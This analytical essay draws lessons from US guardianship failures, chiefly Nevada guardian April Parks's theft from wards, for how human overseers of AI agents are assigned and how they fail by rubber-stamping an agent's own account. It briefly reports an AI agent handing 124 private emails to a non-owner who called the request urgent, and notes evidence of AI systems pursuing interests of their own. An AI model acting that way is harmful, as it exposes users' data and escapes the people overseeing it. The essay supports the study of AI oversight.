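# What guardianship law's failures teach about assigning human overseers to AI agents

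## What guardianship is, and what it has in common with overseeing AI agents

Guardianship is a court order that gives one person or organisation, the guardian, legal power to make decisions for an adult whom a judge has found unable to manage some or all of their own affairs. That adult is called the ward, though newer American laws tend to use "protected person" or "person subject to guardianship". Each US state runs its own system, and terms vary. Many states use "guardian" for someone who decides about health and daily life and "conservator" for someone who handles money, while California uses "conservatorship" for both when the ward is an adult. "Guardianship" is also the general term for all of these arrangements.

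Guardianship depends on supervision, because a judge gives one person a great deal of power over another and then has to monitor how that person uses it, sometimes for decades. Judges have often done this badly, and journalists, auditors and legislators have documented the failures at length. Companies and lawmakers are now setting up a similar arrangement for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human involvement at each step. They assign a named person to supervise the agent and to answer for that supervision. The guardianship record matters to them because it contains so many supervisors who formally held the role but changed nothing.

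### How a guardianship runs

A guardianship case starts with a petition asking a court to appoint a guardian. Often a relative or friend files it and offers to serve, but sometimes the proposed guardian is a professional or public one. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Ensuring Trust* (2018), based on a year-long inquiry, describes the usual process. The petition identifies the adult, explains what has gone wrong and lists the relatives. Courts generally also want a report from a medical professional who has recently evaluated the adult, and some want a plan for housing and care. In some states the judge appoints a lawyer for the adult. Some courts send a visitor to meet the adult independently and report on whether they need a guardian.

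The court then holds a hearing, where the petitioner generally has to prove incapacity by "clear and convincing evidence", a test stricter than the "more likely than not" of ordinary civil cases and looser than the criminal standard. *The Political Economy of Conservatorship* (Harris, 2024) notes that other rules vary by state, with only some states requiring the adult to attend and only some guaranteeing a lawyer. Many hearings last a few minutes. The judge then grants, modifies or dismisses the petition.

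A guardianship order can be full or limited. Under a full order, the ward loses the right to make medical decisions, buy or sell property, manage money, marry, and choose where to live or whom to see. Some states also take away the right to vote and serve on a jury. The Senate committee thought that, apart from prison and civil commitment, possibly no other court process restricts a person's liberty more. A limited order leaves the ward some of these rights but can still remove important ones. Tom Berry, a former probate judge in Maine, told the committee that he granted no full guardianships for at least five of his final years on the bench. Almost all his orders covered only residence, medical care and finances.

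A guardian is a fiduciary, meaning someone the law requires to act in another person's interest and not their own. The guardian's powers can be very broad. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023), a review written for the research arm of the US Department of Justice, lists selling the ward's home, signing contracts in the ward's name and consenting to all medical treatment. A court may also let the guardian charge fees, which come out of the ward's estate. A professional guardian can therefore draw an income from the money he or she controls, and the ward may be unable to notice if the fees are too high.

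Teaster and colleagues stress that guardianship, unlike almost any other kind of case, requires the court to keep working after its decision, because it must check the guardian for as long as the order lasts. They add that judges in some places have an incentive to close cases fast, since that is how they show efficiency. Courts check guardians mainly through written reports. A guardian who handles assets usually files an inventory soon after the appointment and then an accounting, a periodic report of how the ward's money was spent, which is most often due once a year and which someone at the court is supposed to read.

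Whether anyone does depends on staff. A Texas project with three employees and $250,000 had reviewed more than 27,000 guardianship cases in 27 counties by April 2018, and found 43 per cent of them out of compliance with the reporting rules. The reviewers regularly found unauthorised withdrawals, gifts to relatives and friends, and expenses without receipts. Most of the non-compliant guardians were family members or friends. A late report does not mean that a guardian has stolen anything, but a court that never receives the report cannot tell whether the guardian is disorganised or dishonest.

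A judge can remove a guardian for fraud, disobeying court orders, careless management or a conflict of interest. A judge can also end or narrow the guardianship and restore the ward's rights. The Senate committee found that judges rarely do either. Restoration is rare partly because many wards never regain capacity, but the committee thought it was rare even among people who had recovered or should never have had a guardian.

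### How many guardianships there are, and how much abuse

Nobody knows how many American adults have a guardian. The usual figure is about 1.3 million open cases, with some $50 billion in assets. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that works on court administration, published that estimate in 2016, based on uneven reports from selected states. Teaster and colleagues call it the best available estimate, though Harris thinks it is probably too low. In 2011 the center had estimated 1.5 million by projecting from just four states, the ones that could separate adult guardianships from their other cases. That estimate left out conservatorships of property, and the center warned that the true total might be under 1 million or over 3 million. When Teaster and colleagues surveyed state court administrators, only some states, at least 14, could readily produce a count of their own cases.

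The evidence on abuse is worse. *Elder Abuse* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, concluded that the extent of abuse by guardians is unknown because states lack reliable counts of guardians, older wards and abuse cases. Seven congressional hearings over almost thirty years did not establish the extent either, nor did a 2010 GAO investigation that collected hundreds of allegations.

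In a 2014 survey, about two-thirds of the responding courts had taken action against at least one guardian for misconduct or serious failure in the previous three years. Misconduct evidently turns up in most courts sooner or later, but the survey doesn't show how common it is among guardians. The Texas reviewers went through about a thousand cases per county, and one bad guardian in three years among that many would be a low rate, but the survey result is equally consistent with a high one.

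The data have this gap because states lack reliable ways to learn of abusive guardians, which matters for the comparison with AI. A state can learn of abuse through the guardian's own reports, complaints, adult protective services (the agencies that investigate mistreatment of vulnerable adults), or visitors whom the court sends to see the ward. Teaster and colleagues found all four routes weak in practice: courts do not always receive or read the reports, most states have no formal complaint process, the protective agencies only sometimes tell the court, and most places have no visitors. A court that does not look for abuse finds little of it, so its statistics resemble those of a court with honest guardians. Press coverage, by contrast, favors the most sensational stories. The documented cases can therefore show how guardianships fail, but not how often.

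Teaster and colleagues also distinguish abuse by a guardian from systemic abuse, which an angry public tends to conflate. Abuse by a guardian is what a particular guardian does to a particular ward. Systemic abuse lies in how courts appoint and monitor guardians: they issue orders broader than the ward needs, repeatedly appoint the same guardian despite a conflict of interest, and don't review fees or check whether the ward still needs a guardian. Convicting a guardian of theft addresses that guardian's abuse but can leave these court practices unchanged.

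Harris would go further. She traces how guardianship was used to take land, labour and money from Native Americans and from free Black Americans before the Civil War, and argues that what reformers call flaws may be the features that made the institution useful to the people who ran it. If she is right, better monitoring would preserve an institution that should be abolished. Her argument matters less for studying how supervisors fail, since nobody proposes to copy guardianship for AI. But it is a good reason not to assume that guardianship worked well until individual bad actors spoiled it.

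### Three ways to match the roles

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, defines AI agents as systems with the technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks autonomously, with only limited human involvement. The user supplies a goal and the agent chooses the steps. An agent told to rearrange an afternoon around a dentist's appointment may read several calendars, write to the people concerned and propose new times. Nobody approves the individual messages unless somebody has set the agent up to ask first. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, as distinct from the company that built it. A named overseer is an identified person whom the deployer assigns to supervise the agent and answer for that supervision. The European Union's AI Act has a rule of this sort for high-risk systems.

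There is more than one way to lay guardianship over this, and the choice decides which failures come into view.

Perhaps the most natural comparison, though an imperfect one, treats the agent as the ward and the overseer as its guardian. The agent acts in the world but cannot be held legally responsible for what it does, so a person has to be. On this view, the typical failure is neglect. Teaster and colleagues' list of systemic faults in guardianship includes caseloads above twenty wards per guardian, untrained guardians, and arrangements that nobody revisits. An employee listed as the overseer of two hundred agents is in much the same position, as is one who changes jobs while the agent keeps running. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares agents that nobody can identify or switch off to space junk. The comparison with guardianship fails on loyalty, because a guardian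 works for the ward, while an overseer owes the agent nothing and is there largely to protect other people from it.

In this comparison, the AI agent is the guardian and the overseer is the court. The agent holds delegated power over someone's money, files or customers, and has considerable discretion in using it. The overseer approves certain steps in advance and checks the rest afterwards. The comparison draws attention to the supervisor who approves whatever arrives. A judge knows the ward's situation mostly from what the petitioner and the guardian have filed, and an overseer often knows the task mostly from the agent's own summary. In both roles, most requests are probably fine, and approving one takes only a moment, while refusing one requires finding out something that isn't in the file.

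*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loan-servicing agent that proposes freezing customers' accounts and a human who reviews three hundred of its proposals a day. Over eight hours without a break, that allows 96 seconds for each, roughly the pace of the quicker guardianship hearings. The reviewer, who corresponds to the court in this comparison, approved the freezes but did not actually supervise the agent.

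Self-reporting is a problem in both guardianship and AI oversight. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that an agent's explanation of its own conduct is a story produced after the fact, and that regulators should rely only on records that the surrounding infrastructure captures as events happen. Similarly, a probate auditor gets better evidence from bank statements than from a guardian's summary of them. The paper calls infrastructure records the "sole source of ground truth", which may be too strong, since a log of actions does not always reveal what an agent was trying to do. Still, it seems right that an overseer should look at infrastructure records first.

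The remaining possibility is to treat the people the agent affects as the wards and the overseer as the guardian of their interests. The borrowers with frozen accounts did not choose the agent, may not know it exists and cannot inspect it. This matching explains conflicts of interest, because the deployer pays the overseer and gains when the agent works fast and nobody stops it, much as a guardian's fees can conflict with the ward's interest in keeping costs low. But it leaves nobody in the role of the court. The borrowers are also competent adults, who might reasonably prefer a working complaints line to a guardian they did not ask for.

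All three comparisons are useful, but for approval and monitoring the closest one treats the agent as the guardian and the overseer as the court. Approval and monitoring are the tasks most deployers have in mind when they put a human in charge of an agent, and the ones at which courts have the longest record of failure. Treating the affected people as wards works better for questions about pay and loyalty, and treating the agent as the ward works better for questions about who is responsible for an agent that everyone has forgotten.

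### Where the comparison breaks

A ward is a person with rights and wishes. Much of guardianship law exists to protect those from the guardian and the court, which is why ending or narrowing an order takes evidence and a hearing. AI agents have no rights under current law, so a deployer can pause one or cut its permissions without either. Stopping an agent should therefore be far easier than ending a guardianship, and where it is hard, the reasons will be commercial or technical.

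But AI agents, unlike guardians, can be copied. A court appoints one guardian for one ward and can at least try to keep count. A deployer can duplicate a trained system as often as it likes, and a single platform may deal with millions of people, a difference that Kolt takes from earlier work on AI and loyalty. A flawed instruction then appears in every copy at once, and guardianship has no equivalent of thousands of guardians making the same mistake at the same time.

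Speed is the most serious difference. Annual accountings suit cases where a dishonest guardian needs months to empty an estate. Courts take weeks at best to act, but an AI agent may finish the whole task, mistakes included, before the overseer has opened the notification. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe a "speed mismatch" when harm arrives before a supervisor can understand the situation and react.

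Punishment doesn't carry over to AI agents either. A human guardian can lose the position, the fees and, in bad cases, their liberty, and knowing this presumably makes some guardians behave better. An agent has no assets or career to protect. According to Kolt, agents also often fail because they lack competence, not because they have bad motives, though he notes growing evidence that some AI systems pursue something like interests of their own. Either way, the threat of removal has to influence the people around the agent.

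A deployer can restrict an AI agent in a way that a probate judge cannot restrict a guardian. If a court forbids a guardian to sell a house, a determined guardian may sell it anyway, but a deployer can build the system so that the agent has no means of selling it.

### Agency law, the more usual comparison

Most legal scholars who write about AI agents start with the law of agency rather than guardianship. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of that law, an agency relationship arises when one person (the agent) agrees with another (the principal) to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Lawyers, brokers and employees are agents in this sense, and like guardians, they are fiduciaries. The *Restatement* currently treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents, so these scholars use agency law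 more as a source of ideas than as a set of binding rules.

Kolt draws four problems from it. An agent knows things that its principal does not. Its authority is never fully spelled out. For example, an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website doesn't specify which sales tactics are allowed. The agent may serve someone other than the principal, and it may hand work on to further agents. Kolt doubts that any of the usual remedies carry over to AI agents. Bonuses and penalties depend on the agent wanting money, an AI agent has nothing to lose from penalties after the event, and monitoring is hard when systems act at superhuman speed and scale. He argues that human oversight is not enough on its own, and cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price's observation that it is somewhat circular to ask people to check systems built to outperform people.

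Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic. They treat agency law as a specification for software rather than applying it directly. The specification lists harms to avoid and goals to meet, and they ask what engineers can do about each item. Much of their answer relies on the interfaces through which programs send each other requests, because an interface's owner decides which requests to accept. This works rather well for authority but less well for loyalty, and they find the duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest missing from current computer science.

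Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that AI agents and their users have a principal-agent relationship at all. Agency law presupposes one principal and one agent, but the company that trains the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer who builds an application around it and the user who types the request all shape what an AI agent does. The user cannot see most of this influence. Cheong and colleagues also conclude that AI agents fail each of the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. In one of their examples, an agent gave 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, to someone who was not its owner and had merely called the request urgent. It did so because it could not reliably tell whose instructions counted, not because of a bribe or grudge.

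Agency law is the better guide to what an AI agent should be allowed to do and who is liable when it does something else, because it starts from consent and instruction, which is how people set AI agents to work. It is less useful on the overseer. In the ordinary agency case, the principal picks the agent, gives the orders and watches the results in person. In guardianship, the person with the most at stake cannot do the watching, so the law appoints a third party to do it and relies on that third party to pay attention. A named overseer is a third party of this kind, at least for a borrower with a frozen account. A deployer could use both comparisons, since they answer different questions.

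### Blame, control and oversight

An overseer who cannot prevent harm may still be useful to the deployer as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash.

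Her fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish reads the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people aboard a heavily automated aircraft, in a similar way. She sees the same risk for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. These are interpretations of a few famous accidents and do not measure how often the wrong person is blamed. Elish also grants that the operators at Three Mile Island made real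 errors. She objects that the story left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had tolerated a faulty filter for weeks.

The reviewer of three hundred proposals a day fits Elish's description. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the deployer remains legally answerable for the frozen accounts whatever the reviewer clicked, and the approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. That may not protect the reviewer inside the company, where managers decide whom to discipline. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* uses Elish's phrase for a different evasion, in which rules that describe agents as "deciding" shift responsibility to the software. It proposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the firms that deploy agents.

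A court employee who has thousands of accountings to read and no authority to question any of them is closer to a moral crumple zone than a guardian who steals. The guardian is not one, because he or she had ample power.

Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight helps clarify what such a person would need. In their usage, control prevents failures before or during an action. Oversight works through policy or after the event, by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people a reason to avoid the next one. It can prevent harm only if it triggers some form of control. A judge exercises control by leaving the power to sell the house out of the order, while a clerk who finds the sale in next year's accounting exercises oversight, which may be of little use to a ward who has already moved out. With AI agents, a spending limit enforced by the software is control and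 a weekly review of the logs is oversight. Requiring a human to approve each action is control only if that person can understand the request in the time available and refuse it, and Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a human merely to tick a box.

They accept that oversight after the fact can work. Banks catch some fraud days later, and this works because they can reverse the payments. But they say the deployer should have to show that the supervision suits the particular risk. For cases where nothing better exists, they suggest a crude measure that multiplies the share of activity the supervision covers by the share of failures it detects and the share of those it can remedy. If an overseer sees half of what an agent does, spots 40 per cent of the harmful actions in that half, and can undo half of those, the overseer corrects one harmful action in ten.

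## Nevada: a court that approved what guardians asked for

Clark County contains Las Vegas and about 72 per cent of Nevada's people. April Parks was one of its busiest private guardians for several years. She ran a company called A Private Professional Guardian from an office in Boulder City and often had between 50 and 100 wards at a time. In 2019 a judge sent her to prison for stealing from them. The county's family court had made her their guardian, on petitions that she and her lawyers filed.

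### How Parks obtained wards

A petition needed medical support. The digest attached to the Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 78* lists three acceptable forms: a physician's certificate, a letter from a state agency that carries out investigations, or a certificate from anyone else the court found qualified. Parks relied on the third. KTNV (2015), a Las Vegas television station, reported that one physician assistant's name (a clinician who is not a doctor) appeared repeatedly in her cases.

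With the certificate, she could ask for a temporary guardianship, which a court can grant quickly when someone seems to be in immediate danger. According to CrimeReads' *On the Perils of Adult Guardianship*, emergency guardianships across the country nearly always become permanent. In Clark County, a hearing officer called the guardianship commissioner usually decided these cases in place of a judge.

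The ward might know nothing about any of this. A lawyer at the Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada told KNPR's *Guardianship System Still Under Scrutiny* (2019) that some people had not known a court case existed. Karen Kelly, who runs the county's public guardian office, told legislators in *Clark County Public Guardian* (2024) that before the reforms, older and disabled adults often entered guardianship without knowing about it or having a chance to be heard. Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple, found out when Parks arrived at their house and moved them to an assisted living home. Parks and her staff then inventoried the couple's belongings and sold what they could. It took the Norths 22 months to get out.

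### Barbara Lasco's four months as a ward

The fullest account of a single case comes from Brenda Ralphs, whose aunt, Barbara Lasco, was briefly Parks's ward. Ralphs told the story to the Nevada Supreme Court Guardianship Commission, and the transcript is in its *Verbatim Public Comment* (2015). The account is a relative's, and nobody spoke for Parks, though the state's chief justice questioned Ralphs closely about the details.

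In January 2014 Lasco was a 92-year-old widow living alone in her condominium. She handled her own money and hired help when she needed it. She was hard of hearing, which made conversation difficult. In case she became unable to cope, she had put her home and all but one of her accounts in a living trust, which lets a chosen successor take over someone's property without a court order.

On 13 January, a physician assistant who had seen Lasco two or three times signed a certificate and a letter recommending a guardian. According to Ralphs, the examination date was blank, and the papers did not clearly state that Lasco was incompetent. Ralphs also thought a physician assistant had no legal power to sign, but this is less certain, because the court could accept any signer it found qualified.

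Parks and her law firm used these papers to petition for a temporary guardianship. The petition mentioned the trust and proposed that Parks take it over too. The commissioner approved the petition even though it gave him notice that Lasco had already picked someone else to manage her affairs.

Ralphs, who lived in Seattle, heard about the case when a paralegal at Parks's law firm phoned to ask for information. She never received written notice, and as far as she could tell the first hearing was already over. Ralphs said Parks threatened to have the police take Lasco away in handcuffs unless Lasco went to a nursing home in Boulder City. When Ralphs asked who would hear a complaint about Parks, Parks answered "no one".

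Ralphs hired a lawyer and flew in for the second hearing. Lasco walked into the courtroom, which the physician assistant had said she could not do, and spoke for herself. The commissioner ruled that she would have to see a neurologist to prove her competence. Two months later, another woman read out a statement from Ralphs, recorded in the Nevada Supreme Court Guardianship Commission's *Verbatim Public Comment* (2016). Ralphs objected that requiring a neurologist set a much higher standard than the one for taking her aunt's rights away. She was surely right, since Lasco had been put under guardianship on the basis of a form with no examination date.

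Ralphs arranged for a neurologist to see Lasco the next day. The neurologist judged her competent, and the guardianship ended after about four months. Lasco had paid Parks $120 an hour and Parks's lawyers $350 an hour, and had also paid the neurologist and her own lawyer. Ralphs put the total at $19,000 to $20,000. Lasco never had to leave her condominium, and Ralphs called her aunt lucky compared with Parks's other wards.

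### The prosecution

Local reporters had been writing about Parks since early 2015, but nobody reviewed her accounts thoroughly until she had given up her cases. In December 2015 she began resigning from 58 of them, blaming a new law that required professional guardians to hold a licence, and the following spring she moved to Pennsylvania. The public guardian, a county office for people who have nobody else to act as their guardian, took over 39 of the cases, and its lawyers began reviewing her bills.

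The lawyers found that Parks charged twice for the same service on the same day and billed several hours a month, at $170 an hour, for opening a ward's mail, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Questions surround professional guardian who left Nevada* (2016). She left a few hundred dollars in the account, whatever the size of the estate. One 90-year-old ward, whom Parks had charged more than $11,000, was taping her shoes together because Parks would not buy her a new pair. Norman Weinstock was Parks's ward for six years, until a court decided in 2016 that he could make his own decisions. The lawyers counted more than $23,000 in double billing in his case alone. A judge ordered Parks to return $22,000 that she had taken from him without approval, but she filed for bankruptcy, which froze collection.

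A grand jury indicted her in 2017 on 212 felony charges. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Grand jury indicts Nevada guardian on more than 200 charges* lists 42 counts of theft, 37 of exploiting an older or vulnerable person, 74 of filing false documents, 58 of perjury and one of racketeering. False documents and perjury account for 132 of the charges, well over half. Prosecutors put the losses at about $559,000 from 150 people between 2011 and 2016, an average of roughly $3,700 each, which could pass for ordinary fees in most estates.

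In November 2018 Parks entered the equivalent of a no-contest plea, which accepts conviction without admitting the facts. Prosecutors put the overbilling and theft at more than $550,000 from hundreds of victims, and authorities called it the biggest elder exploitation case Nevada had ever prosecuted (Associated Press, *Ex-Appointed Guardian Admits Exploiting Wards Of The Court*). On 4 January 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Ex-Nevada guardian to serve up to 40 years behind bars*, 2019). Her office manager received 7 to 18 years and her husband 2 to 5 (Las Vegas Sun, *Ex-appointed guardian gets prison*).

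But the criminal case covered only part of the harm. The Norths had lost their home, most of their possessions and nearly two years, and in their case the indictment alleged a theft of $1,300 through overbilling. Parks had told KTNV in 2015 that guardians "marshal the assets" and that they do so on instruction. She was partly right, because most of what happened to the Norths followed from the court's order.

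### Why the court kept approving

An honest commissioner who worked the way this one did would have approved many of the same petitions, so corruption isn't needed to explain the orders. Several people who addressed the commission blamed corruption, but the indictment charged Parks, her husband, her business partner and her former lawyer, and no officer of the court.

For one thing, he mostly heard from the petitioner. Parks came with a lawyer, while the ward often had no lawyer and no notice, and so could hardly tell him that the petition was mistaken. Lasco did tell him at her second hearing, but even then he gave more weight to the certificate than to her.

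The petitioner also supplied the evidence. KTNV's *Guardianship crimes occurred in courtroom* reported that the court had let Parks rely on fraudulent medical records to prove that people needed a guardian. Elizabeth Indig told the commission that the certificate Parks filed about her mother was incomplete and illegible. A clerk with a checklist can catch a blank date or an illegible page, but to catch a competent forgery, someone has to phone the doctor or visit the ward. The court hired an investigator only after the scandal broke.

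The court also had no routine way to find out when it had been wrong. A family or hospital whose petition is wrongly refused will probably come back, but when a petition is wrongly granted, the person best placed to object has just lost control of the money that would pay a lawyer. The Nevada Supreme Court Guardianship Commission's *Agenda and Meeting Materials* (2015) records that Chief Justice James Hardesty, the commission's chairman, reviewed four years of the Supreme Court's docket, and that a member of the public later referred to his finding that there had been no appeals. A trial court could easily take the lack of appeals as evidence that its decisions were right. When one commission member suggested that families could appeal or file an objection, Ralphs asked how the average person was supposed to know how to do that.

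Even when guardians filed reports, these did not reliably reveal problems. In early 2016 Christine Miller, the first lawyer in a Legal Aid pilot scheme, told the commission about a man with a brain injury whose guardian had just reported that everything was fine. The guardian had not been paying the man's care home, which was owed close to $20,000 and might soon evict him. Miller found this out within two months of starting work.

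Even the number of wards was uncertain. When three senior judges asked for the commission in May 2015, they stated that the Clark County court had 8,737 open adult guardianships. The Nevada Supreme Court Guardianship Commission's *Final Report* (2016) put the figure at 2,805 by September 2016. About 65 new cases had arrived each month, so the drop must have come mainly from the review of old files that the chief justice had requested. In effect, about two-thirds of the guardianships listed as open were no longer active, presumably in many cases because the ward had died years before.

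### How often courts said yes

Older national evidence suggests that Clark County was not unusual. In 1986 and 1987, Associated Press reporters examined more than 2,200 guardianship files picked at random from courts in every state and the District of Columbia. Their main story, *Guardianship* (1987), reported that 44 per cent of proposed wards had no lawyer and 49 per cent were not at their hearing. A quarter of the files held no sign of a hearing. About a third had no medical evidence, and in 16 per cent the only evidence came from the person asking for the guardianship. In a later law review article, Barnes (2003) adds that many of the hearings lasted five minutes or less, but reverses the figure on lawyers, saying that 44 per cent of people had one.

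The best source on approval rates is a 1994 study by the Center for Social Gerontology, a research and advocacy group. Its researchers sat in on hearings in ten states, read the court files and telephoned petitioners. *Wards of the State* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2007) summarises the results. Courts granted 94 per cent of requests. Most hearings took no more than 15 minutes, and a quarter took less than five. Only about a third of the people facing guardianship had a lawyer, doctors rarely testified, and just 13 per cent of the orders limited the guardian's powers.

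A judge who spends five minutes on a petition, with no opponent in the room and no doctor to question, has little chance of picking out the ones that should fail. Granting 94 per cent of petitions could still be right, since families do not usually go to court over a relative who is managing well. But if fifteen in every hundred should have failed rather than six, the judge would be unlikely to notice.

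These numbers are more than thirty years old, and many states have since rewritten their laws, partly because of the Associated Press stories. Nobody seems to have collected better numbers. CrimeReads reports that there are still no reliable statistics on how many petitions judges reject, though people believe the number is small.

Keith and Wacker (1993) examined 1,160 court records in *Implementation of Recommended Guardianship Practices and Outcomes of Hearings for Older Persons*. Whether the proposed ward attended the hearing was unrelated to the outcome, which fits Lasco's experience. People who had hired their own lawyer were more likely to get a limited order or see the petition fail. The lawyers may not have caused this difference, because someone able to find and pay a lawyer is probably in better shape than someone who isn't.

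Court-appointed lawyers could be close to useless. In Fort Lauderdale they received $125 for a brief interview. The psychiatrist Dennis Koson, who reviewed 200 cases there, told the Associated Press that they advised the judge to skip the hearing 90 per cent of the time. In 44 per cent of the cases, the ward's lawyer also sat on the committee that decided whether the ward was competent. In Kansas, a court-appointed lawyer waived the hearing for an 82-year-old woman, Minnie Monoff, without speaking to her. He told the Associated Press that he had believed the sworn petition and was worried about her being at home in the summer heat. He meant well, but his only information came from the petitioner, whom he was supposed to be checking. The sheriff then took Monoff from her house, and it took her five weeks to get free.

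### A lawyer who takes the ward's side

Nevada's Supreme Court created its commission in June 2015, after the Review-Journal had run a series on the county's private guardians. The commission met fifteen times and heard more than nine hours of public comment. Its members included private guardians and others who worked in the system, and Ralphs asked how anyone could expect such people to fix it. Its recommendations were still fairly tough. It wanted every person facing guardianship to have a lawyer, whatever their means, paid for by adding $1.50 to the fee for recording documents. It also wanted sworn proof that someone had personally handed the ward the petition, the ward present at every hearing unless there was a good reason otherwise, and a specific finding by the judge that nothing less restrictive would work.

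The legislature passed a bill of rights for wards in 2017. Wendlberger (2021), in *Guardianship in Nevada*, counts 19 rights in it, including the rights to a lawyer, to notice of all proceedings, to visitors and to as much independence as possible. From October 2017, the Clark County court appointed a Legal Aid lawyer for anyone who could not hire their own.

These lawyers argue for what the client wants. If a client is too ill to give instructions, the lawyer defends the client's legal and constitutional rights. A guardian ad litem, whom a court appoints, instead says what would be best for the person and may end up agreeing with the petitioner. Clark County had once run a small guardian ad litem program, which was "judged unsuccessful", according to the Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada's *Report on First Full Year of Operations Under Nevada's Right to Counsel* (2018).

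One of the report's examples is a 76-year-old woman it calls Ginger. The manager of her apartment complex told the police she could not look after herself, and they took her to a hospital against her will. A general practitioner watched her for a few minutes and wrote that she needed a guardian for everything. The hospital hired a professional guardian to file the petition, partly so that someone could enrol her in benefits that would pay the hospital's bill. Up to this point, her case looks much like one of Parks's. But Ginger objected, and the court appointed a Legal Aid lawyer, who demanded a trial. After hearing Ginger testify, the judge let her go home.

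In the first year, which ended in September 2018, Legal Aid opened 907 cases and closed 146. Of the closed cases, 40 per cent ended with the guardianship denied or avoided, and another 19 per cent ended with an existing guardianship terminated. In 38 per cent, the lawyers got the guardian changed, recovered property or enforced one of the client's rights.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound. Forty per cent of 146 is about 58 people, or 6 per cent of the cases opened that year. Closed cases are also a skewed sample, because the lawyer's job ends when a judge rejects a petition, whereas a client who gets a guardian may need the lawyer for years, which keeps the case open. Some guardianships also ended because the client had died. The report doesn't give the rate at which the same court refused petitions before 2017, so there is no baseline. Several other things had changed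 at the same time, including that judges had taken over these decisions from the commissioner. Legal Aid was also reporting on its own programme, in a year when it planned to hire seven more lawyers.

A later figure is more useful because it counts petitions instead of closed cases. In 2021, Legal Aid's lawyers defeated 25 per cent of the guardianship petitions in Clark County, usually because the person did not need a guardian, according to Bloomberg Government's *Guardians' Abuses Persist as One State's Easy Fix Goes Unmatched* (2023). This figure also comes from Legal Aid. But courts in the 1994 study turned down 6 per cent of petitions, and the difference suggests that a good share of the petitions that used to be granted would have failed if someone had opposed them. The two figures come from different places and are almost three decades apart, so the size of the gap means little, but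 I would be surprised if those differences explained all of it.

The reform does not seem to have discouraged people from filing. The Clark County court received about 66 petitions a month in 2015 and about 65 a month in the first year of guaranteed lawyers. By Kelly's figures, the public guardian's caseload grew from 369 people in 2016 to 862 in June 2024. This need not count against the reform, because the office takes people who have no one else. An ageing county, or private guardians leaving the business as Parks did, would increase its caseload whatever the lawyers achieved. But the growth does rule out any claim that Nevada solved the problem by needing fewer guardians of every kind.

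The lawyers are stretched, too. In January 2023 Legal Aid had 15 lawyers for 2,344 open adult cases, about 156 each, and its $3.2 million budget also covered its work for children. Most other states have not followed Nevada. Many promise a right to counsel, but Erica Wood, formerly of the American Bar Association's commission on ageing, told Bloomberg Government that it can be "an empty right" where courts do not reliably appoint a lawyer or the state does not pay for one.

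Old habits also persist in Nevada's courts. At a meeting in December 2024, a judge on the state's permanent guardianship commission said that her orders contained neither findings of fact nor anything about less restrictive alternatives, eight years after the original commission had called for such findings. This was partly because banks often reject long orders, as another member pointed out. The Nevada Supreme Court Guardianship Commission's *Meeting Summary* (2024) records a sensible suggestion to issue two documents, a full one with the reasons and a short one for the bank. Members also heard that courts run background checks on proposed guardians only when a judge has concerns, so a guardian who raises none is not checked.

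### When an AI agent writes its own petition

An approver who sees only an AI agent's own account of why an action is needed is in the commissioner's position. Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a set of customer records, saying they are duplicates. The agent may have misread the files, in which case its request would be mistaken but as sincere as the petition that Minnie Monoff's lawyer believed.

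A longer explanation from the agent would not help much, just as a longer petition from Parks would not have helped Lasco much. For decisions that are hard to reverse, a deployer could assign a second reviewer who has separate access to the facts and looks for reasons to refuse. When an action affects a particular person, such as a borrower whose account an agent proposes to freeze, asking that person first may be quicker.

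## Guardians with a financial interest: Yvonne Murphy and Rebecca Fierle

A reviewer who is supposed to look for reasons to refuse will probably find fewer if approving pays better than refusing. Guardianship law in New York, Florida and California tries to prevent this by restricting how a guardian may profit from a ward beyond court-approved fees. Guardians in all three states still profited in other ways for years, and often a judge or court employee knew enough to ask questions.

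Yvonne Murphy, a professional guardian in New York, hired her own company to care for her wards, so she had a conflict of interest in how she spent their money. Rebecca Fierle, a professional guardian in Florida, took payments from a hospital group that was asking courts to appoint her. Her conflict began earlier, when it was still undecided whether a patient should have a guardian at all.

### Murphy and her home-care company

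Murphy founded Beacon Eldercare, a home-care agency in Queens, in January 2006. Four months later she took the one-day course that qualified her as a guardian. In 2024 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that she had controlled the money and health care of more than 100 people over a decade. Its reporters examined three years of Beacon's client lists, made public through a lawsuit, and found at least 20 instances of Murphy referring a ward to Beacon. She was the ward's guardian in 12 of them and the court-appointed care coordinator in the other eight. Beacon received $1.5 million from wards in those three years, about a quarter of its income. The full number of referrals is almost certainly higher, since Murphy worked in the system for more than 15 years.

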